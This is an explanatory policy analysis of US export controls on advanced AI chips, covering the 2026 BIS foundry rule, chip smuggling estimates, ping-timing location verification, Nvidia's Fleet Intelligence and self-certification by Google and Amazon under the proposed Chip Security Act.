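BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. The Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) that the two transistor-count routes are now closed to any designer that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a country on BIS's existing lists, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a design company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count.

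| Designer | Can it become approved? | Can it count as authorized? | Can its chips pass on transistor count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google or Amazon | already approved | not needed | not needed |
| German start-up with no foreign parent | yes, if it applies | yes, but from 2027 only for 180 days after applying | yes |
| Singaporean start-up with no foreign parent | yes, if it applies | no | not since November 19, 2026 |
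| German start-up with a Chinese parent | no | no | not since November 19, 2026 |

The rescission also ended the worldwide license requirement. Licenses are now needed mainly for shipments to the listed countries and the five added ones, or to companies with a Chinese or other arms-embargoed parent. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips, so the rule's destination condition is not limited to China and the other listed countries. TPUs that Google ships straight from Taiwan to Finland are therefore subject to the EAR, even though they need no license to go there. This makes the Chip Security Act more likely to cover them.

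TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customer had a US license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order chips made with 28- and 40-nanometer processes if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters. TSMC now also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

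### How much a check at the foundry can achieve

The foundry's main advantage is that it can stop production. TSMC halted orders within about a day of the new rule, whereas the Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year just to write its requirements. The check also doesn't require the chip to have a secret key, firmware or a connection to a server.

The 2025 rule would probably have stopped Sophgo. As a Chinese company it could not have become an approved or authorized designer, and the Ascend die almost certainly has too many transistors to pass the rule's limit. A front company set up in Taiwan with hidden Chinese owners would have had a better chance, because it could have claimed authorized status, and the foundry's own vetting would have been the main obstacle. From 2027 such a company will also have to apply to BIS, but it could still place orders during the 180 days while its application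 is pending. If the deception is discovered only when someone takes a chip apart, as happened with Sophgo, the foundry will already have shipped the dies.

A foundry knows little about a chip once it has left the packaging plant. Nvidia is an approved designer, so a GPU that a smuggler later takes to China passes the foundry's check. So does a TPU that Google rents to a customer who gave a false name. TSMC can establish that Google designed the chip, but not which data center it ends up in, who uses it or for what purpose.

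BIS can claim authority over chips made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, but SMIC is not going to turn away Huawei or send BIS quarterly reports about it. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may take over some of SMIC's production of advanced AI chips for Huawei, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In response, the Commerce Department has told American equipment makers by letter to stop certain shipments to Hua Hong. This can limit how many chips a Chinese foundry makes, but it does not help BIS find out who ordered them.

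The November rule may even reduce what BIS can find out about Chinese accelerators. When a Chinese designer used TSMC, which answers to BIS, TSMC knew the size of the designer's dies and how many it ordered. If the designer moves to SMIC, it will probably get fewer and slower chips, which is the purpose of the rule, but BIS will lose access to that information, which makes oversight harder.

### Could a foundry refuse designs that lack a security mechanism?

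Because TSMC makes nearly all American accelerators, it might also be able to enforce chip-level mechanisms. A rule could forbid foundries to make any data center accelerator that lacks a mechanism such as location verification. The rule would apply to Google's TPUs in Iowa as well as to Nvidia's exports, and no export rule covers both.

Neither the foundry rule nor the Chip Security Act contains such a duty. The foundry rule has no provision on security functions, and the Act exempts foundries such as TSMC from its mechanism requirement.

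BIS might be able to do some of this with its existing powers. Its committee already considers whether an applicant for approved status can guard against diversion, and BIS can suspend or revoke the status. BIS could decide that a designer of data center accelerators meets this test only if its chips have a location function. But this would put little pressure on Google or Amazon. Without approved status, their chips would be presumed to fall under 3A090.a, which covers their accelerators anyway, and a shipment from Taiwan to the United States would still need no license. To make TSMC refuse to manufacture a TPU meant for Iowa, the government would need a rule about manufacturing, and probably a new law.

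A foundry can measure a die, but it would also struggle to tell whether a security function works. Much of a location check is in firmware, which the designer can load or replace after the chip has left the plant. At most, the foundry could confirm that the silicon includes a certain circuit, such as a root of trust (the protected part of a chip that holds its secret key). It would have to rely on the designer's word or an outside laboratory's certificate for the rest. BIS wrote the foundry rule because it did not want foundries to take a customer's word about performance.

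Such a requirement would also need a long lead time if it involved new circuits. CSIS estimates that major design changes take two to three years from concept through validation. If TSMC began refusing designs immediately, it would turn away chips planned long before the requirement existed. A workable rule would have to set a future start date and specify exactly which circuit the foundry should look for.

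## What location verification needs from a chip's designer

Recent Nvidia GPUs can support location checks without a new circuit because each chip already contains a unique secret key, which is the part that takes longest to add. Most of the remaining work is in software. Other accelerators can be checked this way only if their designers have built in something equivalent.

### How many chips smugglers move

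The case for location checks is based on smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is of the same order of magnitude, although it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

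Such estimates extrapolate from the cases that investigators have found. US indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Nobody knows how much smuggling is still hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 percent is.

Some known smuggling cases are very large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Shenzhen vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million. It also describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports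 the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A single shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other routes, including purchases by universities, using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. One importer in the report, already under US scrutiny, had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. Nvidia long played down the problem. It told reporters that building big data centers from smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense (Marketplace, 2025).

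### One check, step by step

Suppose a company in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, has bought a GPU and promised to keep it there. Just across the strait, in Singapore, stands a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. One check goes like this:

1. The landmark server generates a long random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with the secret key in its root of trust and sends the signature back.
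3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives. It then checks the signature against the designer's record of that chip's public key, the half of the key pair that anyone may know.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge is random so that the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. The signature shows that this particular GPU replied, not a cheap computer used in its place.

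Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. Any reply within 20 milliseconds would have shown this. A reply over fiber from Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

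An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence of where the chip is. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes both Johor and most of China. Someone then has to investigate whether the reply was slow because the chip was smuggled or because the connection was badly routed.

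If a smuggler left a small computer in Johor to relay challenges to a GPU in Shenzhen, the replies would arrive too late, because the signal would still have to make the whole trip. But if the smuggler copied the GPU's secret key onto that computer, it could sign the challenges itself, and the server would receive quick, valid replies even though the GPU was no longer in Johor. Reply times are therefore reliable evidence of a chip's location only if its key is well protected.

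Signing takes time too. If a chip needs 5 milliseconds to produce a signature, the maximum distance grows by 500 km. The server can subtract signing time, but only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Subtracting more could make a distant chip appear close. The server's operator would need to get a reliable minimum from the designer or measure one on sample chips.

The calculation also assumes that signals travel through ordinary glass fiber, at 200 km per millisecond. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a government with its own chain of microwave links could send them faster. At that speed, the 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km instead of 1,000, which still rules out Hainan.

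Location is harder to verify in places close to China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to sign a reply and return it to a landmark server in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not in China.

### How accurate the check is

Real connections are slower than the formula assumes. Cables follow coasts and roads, internet companies send traffic through distant exchanges, and data waits in queues at busy routers. A landmark server far from the chip makes all of this worse. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the accuracy of timing methods as roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending mainly on the algorithm and the conditions. It compares them with two other families of methods:

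| Method | How it finds the chip | Usual accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and similar | the chip works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3 to 100 m | signals are weak inside data centers, and faking them can cost as little as $200 |
| Network surroundings | the chip reports nearby cell towers, wifi routers or its internet address | 50 to 500 m in cities | the information is easy to fake, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
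| Ping timing | landmark servers time the chip's signed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | the result is imprecise, and landmark servers have to be fairly close |

The least precise method is the hardest to fake. Its imprecision also matters less than it appears from the table, because a regulator looking for smuggled chips only needs to know that a chip is outside China. IAPS considers this check close to solved and thinks designers should probably add it as soon as possible, but it sees several unresolved difficulties in determining where a chip is. With an uncertainty of 1,000 km, a regulator could not tell France from Germany but could still confirm that a chip in Johor was outside China.

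Operators can calibrate a timing system by measuring how long signals usually take between known places. Estimating distance from those times, instead of assuming a perfect cable, narrows the result but makes it easier to cheat. IAPS points out that an owner could use dark fiber (spare cable without other people's traffic) to get faster replies than usual and make a chip seem closer than it is. The hard limit in the formula does not have this weakness because it already assumes a straight, uncongested cable.

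Repeated checks can also show when a chip's reply time changes. If a chip that has always taken about 4 milliseconds to reply starts taking 9, someone may have moved it, or the owner may have changed internet provider. IAPS would therefore treat the change as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the chip has moved.

The landmark servers should not cost much. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's own report says that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Both figures can be right only if the cheaper system uses existing cloud servers for most of its landmarks. Even the highest figure is less than $2 a year for each of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. That figure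 excludes the investigators who would follow up suspicious results, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

### What only the designer can supply

A government or a cloud company can set up landmark servers without Nvidia's help. The other half of the system is in the chip, and there the designer has to provide five things:

| What the designer supplies | What goes wrong without it | Nvidia's data center GPUs |
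|---|---|---|
| A unique key in each chip | one chip can reply for another | built into recent generations |
| Protected storage for the key | the owner can copy the key to a computer elsewhere | a root of trust, which has passed a government security test on the H100 |
| Signed firmware | the owner can load code that misuses the key | Nvidia signs it, and can check it remotely on the two newest generations |
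| An update route | chips already in use cannot gain the function | exists, but the owner has to install the update |
| A record of serial numbers and keys | nobody knows which chips ought to be replying | Nvidia can recognize its own chips but often doesn't know who has them |

The designer has to arrange for each chip to get its own key during manufacture, because an owner who could load a key later could also keep a copy of it. If a chip lacks its own key, the only fix is a new version of the chip, which takes years. According to Transformer, IAPS thinks a working system could take as little as six months for chips that already have a key.

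Chips protect their keys to different degrees. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, the US government's test for hardware and software that handle secret keys, at Level 2 of four. Level 2 requires that physical tampering leave visible traces. Stronger barriers against someone who opens the device to get at the keys begin at Level 3. The certificate is reassuring about ordinary resellers, but less so about a state laboratory that has the chip to itself and doesn't mind leaving marks. However, each stolen key would let the laboratory hide only one chip, so it would have to repeat the work for every chip it wanted to hide.

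Signed firmware is code that carries the designer's digital signature, and the chip won't run firmware without it. An owner who could replace the firmware might not need to steal the key, because altered code could make the chip sign a batch of challenges for someone else or report a false serial number. Adding location verification through a firmware update matters for the millions of chips already in data centers, but a company that has smuggled a GPU has no reason to install an update that reveals where the GPU is.

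The record is partly an administrative problem. Nvidia can tell from a certificate that a chip is genuine, but a complete record needs information from every company that handles the chip on its way to the user. IAPS proposes a central registry that lists each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location. Without one, correctly locating a chip in Jakarta is of little use, because nobody can tell whether it should be there.

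### What Nvidia has already built

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. The demonstration shows that a GPU designed before the Chip Security Act can identify itself well enough for a timing check, and that rented servers can do the timing. James Petrie, a computing security researcher at the Future of Life Institute, concludes from Nvidia's documentation that the necessary key is already in the processors. But the demonstration had a willing owner, so it doesn't show how the system would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

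Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and described it as an optional service to help data centers monitor the power use, temperature and faults of their GPUs. The company added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The owner installs a small program that collects data from each GPU. Nvidia's technical introduction explains how the program checks a chip's identity. The GPU produces measurements of its firmware, which work like fingerprints, and signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. A remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values recorded when Nvidia built that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

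This covers most of what the designer has to supply for a location check. The software estimates location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, relaying Reuters, says this estimate is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up where an internet address is registered. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country. Nvidia's introduction describes the identity check in detail but not how well the location estimate would resist tampering by the chip's owner.

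The signed identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper GPUs, including the H100, can use only the rest of the software. This is a large gap, because most of the GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 were Hoppers. The H100 demonstration suggests that Hoppers don't lack the key needed for the check, so Nvidia may be able to close the gap with software.

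On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

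The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is less than 2 percent of the Hoppers and Blackwells shipped outside China by October 2025, and less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The new requirement should raise coverage quickly among neoclouds, but it doesn't apply to universities or trading companies, which are among the buyers in the smuggling cases. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

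Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, gives an account consistent with this. He told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Newsroom America describes later private discussions in which, Foster says, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to doubt that some form of location check is feasible on its newest chips.

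### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough public comparison of location verification methods. The paper compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Under geolocation, it considers GPS, network surroundings and ping timing separately.

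Of the location verification methods assessed, only physical inspections and ping timing met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Every other method was not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or too inaccurate. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is more lenient than these criteria, because a company could satisfy it by regularly stating that it still has all its chips.

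The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not beat ping timing in any of them. The result is strong for a simulation because it does not depend on one choice of prices or smuggling rates. It could still be wrong if all the scenarios shared a mistaken assumption, such as how often smugglers would fool the check. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial."

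CSET recommends using a ping system for routine checks and sending inspectors to sites to follow up suspicious results. If policymakers decide to go ahead, it advises BIS to first let each company choose any method that meets the criteria. After a test period, BIS could mandate the best method or continue to let companies choose.

CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. It wants an independent organization, certified by BIS, to operate the landmark and reporting servers, because a designer has a conflict of interest when a check might expose its own customers. Fleet Intelligence is not independent in this way, since Nvidia designs and sells the chips and runs the service that verifies them.

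CSET concludes in the report that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It does not endorse the checks, which it says have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

One of the biggest difficulties is that a smuggler can keep a GPU away from the landmark servers, so BIS would learn only that it had stopped replying. IAPS would count that as suspicious. But broken chips, spares in a warehouse and chips in air-gapped data centers, which have no outside connection for security reasons, don't reply either. If 1 percent of a million exported GPUs didn't reply for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 chips to account for, as many as in one of the large smuggled shipments that Grunewald describes. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group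 that supports the Chip Security Act, proposes on-site audits for air-gapped data centers. This would work for honest owners, but it requires inspectors, and ping timing was supposed to reduce the need for them.

A location check also would not catch remote use. Tech Policy Press points out that a GPU in Singapore could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

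### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. They called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The request was reasonable at the time, because the first version of the Act allowed 180 days for compliance and nobody had shown that every covered chip could meet the requirement. CSET's study and Nvidia's announcement have since answered much of the objection for Nvidia's newest GPUs, but neither shows that other designers' chips are ready.

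Nvidia's main public argument in 2025 was that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The danger is real for a function that can disable a chip remotely, since anyone who stole the controlling key could shut down a customer's data center. But a ping check needs no such function. The chip signs a random number, which reveals nothing about the customer's data and gives the landmark server no control over the chip. An owner can also refuse to take part, though refusing may attract attention.

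The Act does not require kill switches, but it does not prohibit them either, although CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that it does. Nvidia could reasonably worry that a later law would build on the same key and firmware, and Foster plans to introduce such a bill.

The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI. Foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad, and buyers who want the fastest hardware have little choice, but this could change if Chinese production grows. But location checks might also help exporters. IAPS argues that governments would have less reason to ban or license sales to whole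 countries if they could see where chips were.

### Meters, licenses and guarantee processors

A chip could report more than its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Three of the more ambitious ideas would show how much computing a chip does, limit how long it works, or restrict what it may do.

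A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs. This could help enforce rules that depend on the size of a training run, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would reach that total in about 29 days. Each chip would have done only about 10²¹ operations, so a regulator would have to know which chips worked on the same model and add up their meter readings.

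The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers. Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. They could still help with a cooperative cloud company, which can also estimate usage from its billing records without the chip designer's help.

A tamper-resistant meter needs new circuits. In one design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each keep a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, and space is not the problem. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research and development, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four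 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

Time-limited licenses would address the problem of silent chips. An owner would have to keep renewing the license with the designer or a regulator, so a GPU that a smuggler kept offline would stop working when its license expired. Petrie's blocks could also enforce such licenses by cutting off essential circuits until they received a valid one. Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

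Such a license is the kind of kill switch Nvidia objects to, because withholding the renewal stops the chip. The license also has to be built into the chip. If a server maker built a machine that refused to start without a license, the owner could move the GPU to another machine. Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms and cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls.

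A guarantee processor is a second, smaller chip that sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor all the instructions and data entering and leaving the accelerator, count operations and enforce its rules. Because it is separate, its maker could use an open design that several governments could inspect, such as the published root-of-trust designs OpenTitan and Caliptra. It might also be easier to replace or update than circuits inside the accelerator. But all of the accelerator's traffic would have to pass through it, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the accelerator. The processor would also be a single point of failure for the whole system.

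Of the three, a guarantee processor seems the most feasible for a server maker to add without the designer, though only in a limited form. A separate device in the server could record network traffic or reply to location pings with its own key. But its replies would show only its own location, so if someone removed the accelerator and shipped it to China, the device would keep replying from Johor. A tamper-evident seal around both would reveal the removal at the next inspection, much as seals do on nuclear equipment. To make a removed accelerator useless, it would have to stop working without the device, and only the accelerator's designer can make it do that.

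## TPUs and Trainium: when the designer is also the operator

Google and Amazon could add location verification to their accelerators more easily than most companies, because they control the firmware and run most of the data centers where the chips are installed. But outsiders would learn less from the results, because the two companies would be vouching for themselves. How much this matters depends on whether the designer uses the chip itself, rents it out or sells it.

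### Using, renting out and selling

The TPUs that train Google's own Gemini models normally stay in Google's custody from delivery to disposal. A thief would have to take one from a guarded building, or intercept it during shipping or repair, and then make it work. Getting a stolen TPU to work is harder than reusing an Nvidia GPU, because TPUs depend on Google's own servers and network. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the seventh generation as running in liquid-cooled groups of 9,216 chips. Diversion is therefore unlikely. But Google installs the keys, keeps the inventory and would be the first to notice a missing chip, so outsiders would usually learn of a loss only if Google told them.

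Renting out a TPU changes little of this. The customer gets an account, not the hardware, so the chip is no easier to steal, and Google still holds the keys and the inventory. The new risk is that the wrong customer uses the chip remotely. A location check would give the same result whether the customer was Anthropic or a Chinese company using a false name. Only customer checks could tell them apart, and Google would then be vouching for its customers as well as its chips.

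When Google sells a TPU, the buyer can move or resell it. The risk of diversion is then closer to that of an Nvidia GPU, although TPUs are still harder to reuse. Google knows which key belongs to the chip, but only the buyer knows where it is. A buyer who had diverted the chip would not report it missing, and Google might not find out until the chip stopped requesting updates. A location check is more useful for sold chips because Google would be checking another company's account of where they are. Like Nvidia, Google would still have a commercial reason to be lenient with a good customer.

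### Security features of TPUs

Google built security functions into its TPU systems to protect data from attackers and from its own staff. Location verification needs many of the same functions.

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes two roots of trust. Caliptra is built into processors, including TPUs, and gives each one a unique identity, measures its firmware and signs the measurements with a protected key. Titan is a separate, tamper-resistant chip on the motherboard that checks code before the machine starts. A machine that fails the check cannot join Google's production systems. Titan can also block firmware that Google has withdrawn, so an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known weakness.

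If Titan signs the reply to a location check, the reply shows only where the motherboard is. A Caliptra key inside the TPU would travel with the chip, but a regulator would need Google to confirm which TPU generations have one.

Google already uses attestation on TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on personal data without letting Google see the data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company extended its security hardware to TPUs starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. Before a server can handle private data, it has to pass this check:

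1. The server reports what software it has started and proves its identity with keys that Google installed at the factory and tied to the Titan chip.
2. Google's authentication service compares the report with the values it expects.
3. If they match, Google gives the server a secret key.
4. Users' devices send data only to servers that can prove they have this key.

A landmark server would do something similar and also time the reply. But in Private AI Compute, Google holds the expected values and runs the service that compares them. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including the TPU platform but not the AMD-based part that protects the ordinary processors. Such a review is better evidence than a company's own description,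 but it examines a design at one time and cannot establish where a particular TPU is a year later.

### What the TPU 8tx adds

On November 9, 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for companies and governments that want to run models on sensitive data. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that the system combines Google's TPU 8t accelerator with AMD server processors. AMD's security technology checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. According to AMD, data stays encrypted in the server's memory and in transit, and the hardware isolates it while the TPU processes it.

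The 8tx is a new arrangement of existing chips, so the ordinary 8t probably has the same identity function. If so, Google could add a location check to both without designing another TPU. TechRadar gives the accelerator's peak as 12.6 petaFLOPS at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore at least 50,400 (12,600 × 4), more than ten times the main 3A090 threshold.

The identity check is slightly more independent of Google because an AMD processor carries out part of it. The processor presumably still relies on Google to identify which TPUs are genuine. Neither company has published some of the key security details, and Google Cloud still lists the 8tx as "coming soon."

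Encryption can also make oversight harder. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the 8tx lowers the risk of a data center's operator accessing a customer's data, even in another company's building. But a regulator who wanted to know what model the customer was training could not find out by asking the operator to look. The 8tx could still make chips easier to identify, and a location check would still work because it only requires the chip to sign a random number.

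### Trainium and the missing pieces

Amazon builds its cloud servers, including those with Trainium chips, around its Nitro System hardware. Separate cards handle networking and storage, and a security chip on the motherboard protects the firmware. Amazon designed Nitro so that its staff cannot log in to a server and read a customer's data. Customers can get a signed statement of what software their virtual machine has started. In 2024 Amazon announced that it would extend encryption to data passing between the server and Trainium2.

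These features identify and protect the server, but they do not establish that each Trainium chip has its own secret key. Amazon may well have built in such a key, though a regulator would have to ask the company to find out.

Even with a key in every chip, both companies would need to provide or arrange several more things:

- firmware that signs a challenge from an outside server immediately;
- a fast route from that server through the company's internal network to the accelerator;
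- a reliable figure for the shortest time in which the chip can sign;
- a record of the chips' public keys that someone outside the company can use;
- landmark servers that the company does not run.

Delays along the network route matter more for data centers near China. A reply that takes 3 extra milliseconds adds 300 km to the maximum distance, which makes no difference in Finland because it is so far from China. But Google's data center in Changhua County, Taiwan, is less than 200 km from mainland China, so even a reply that took 2 milliseconds in total couldn't rule out that the chip was on the mainland.

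This all looks easier than adding a root of trust to a chip that lacks one. Google and Amazon also have an advantage over Nvidia, because they can install new firmware throughout their own data centers without asking a customer. But they cannot provide independent oversight of their own chips, so an outside party would have to do that.

### Letting an American company certify its own chips

The Chip Security Act might spare them the work. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website would have let a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically certify that all its covered chips were accounted for. Commerce would first have had to determine that the company verifiably kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. The June 2026 version extends the option to other companies that Commerce trusts.

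Under the July 2025 condition, Google could certify TPUs in its Finnish data center, whether it used them itself or rented them out. It could not certify TPUs that a Finnish bank had bought and was running itself. Microsoft could certify its Nvidia GPUs in the same way, because the option depends on who controls the chip, not who designed it.

The July 2025 draft also included a duty to report, but it might not have covered many of Google's chips. It applied to anyone with "a license or other authorization" who got credible information that a chip had been tampered with, or was in a different place or with a different user than the application stated. A shipment to Finland that needs no license has no application to check the chip's location against. If Congress wants certified companies to report losses, making that an explicit condition of certification would be safer.

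### The exclusion for US-headquartered companies

Ownership already matters under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Because of the risk of diversion, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It exempts chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if certain reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file these reports. When Google ships TPUs to its own data center in Singapore, it may therefore be both the company filing the reports and the recipient.

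Selling a chip and renting it out can have different legal results. If a Singaporean bank bought TPUs from Google, the shipment would need a license, but renting the same TPUs from Google in Singapore normally would not. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. The November rule narrows that view for Chinese customers, and the exclusion does not exempt American companies from those limits.

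The table applies both routes to accelerators in Singapore:

| Arrangement | License needed to send the chips? | Who could certify them under the July 2025 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Google owns and runs TPUs, for itself or for renters | no, if the exporter reports | Google |
| Meta buys TPUs and runs them in its own data center | no, if the exporter reports | Meta |
| A local bank buys TPUs and runs them | yes | nobody |
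| Amazon runs Trainium in a local bank's building | depends on who counts as the recipient or end user | Amazon, if its control is secure enough |

The exclusion does not require a chip-level mechanism, and it treats a hyperscaler and a small American start-up alike if neither has a foreign parent. A smuggler with hidden backers could try to set up a company that appeared to qualify, so the exclusion depends on how carefully exporters and BIS check ownership. Shipment reports also cannot establish that the chips are still there a year later. A certification that the company had to renew would cover that period, and the two routes would work better together.

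### The case for certification

The operator of a data center knows better than anyone outside which machine each chip is in, when a technician replaced it and whether it is doing any work. A large cloud company also has little to gain from selling a few thousand accelerators illegally. By doing so, it could lose its place on BIS's list of approved designers and its ability to send chips abroad. Google says it does not have enough TPUs to meet demand, so losing any would also reduce its business.

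Certification could also start long before every accelerator had a location function. It would cover older TPUs and Trainium chips that may lack a suitable key, and it would not require a company to let outside servers contact its accelerators.

A location check might add little when the designer is also the operator. Google puts the keys into its machines, so if it wanted to deceive BIS, it could put the same key into a second device, leave that device near the landmark server and send the TPU somewhere else. The landmark server would then accurately time the wrong device. A location check that Google controls can catch a thief or a dishonest employee, but not deception by Google itself.

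Better handling of the keys would weaken this argument. Each chip could generate its own key pair, and the packaging plant could send the public key straight to an independent registry. An outside laboratory would then have to confirm that the private key could not leave the chip. With these steps, a location check would be much stronger evidence than a statement by Google, but the steps would take more work than the check itself.

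### The case against certification

A company that loses chips has reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of a fine or bad publicity, and it may not know the chips are missing. Epoch AI estimates that Google held TPUs worth almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 0.1 percent of that capacity had gone missing without Google noticing, Google could sign a certificate in good faith and still be wrong by about 4,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,700 TPU v7s.

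A dishonest manager could also falsify a certificate just by entering a wrong number, which would be hard to detect from the certificate alone. To evade a location check, a smuggler has to defeat the chip's security or keep the chip offline, and either could leave evidence. The word "verifiably" in the July 2025 draft is therefore important, and Commerce would need to define it.

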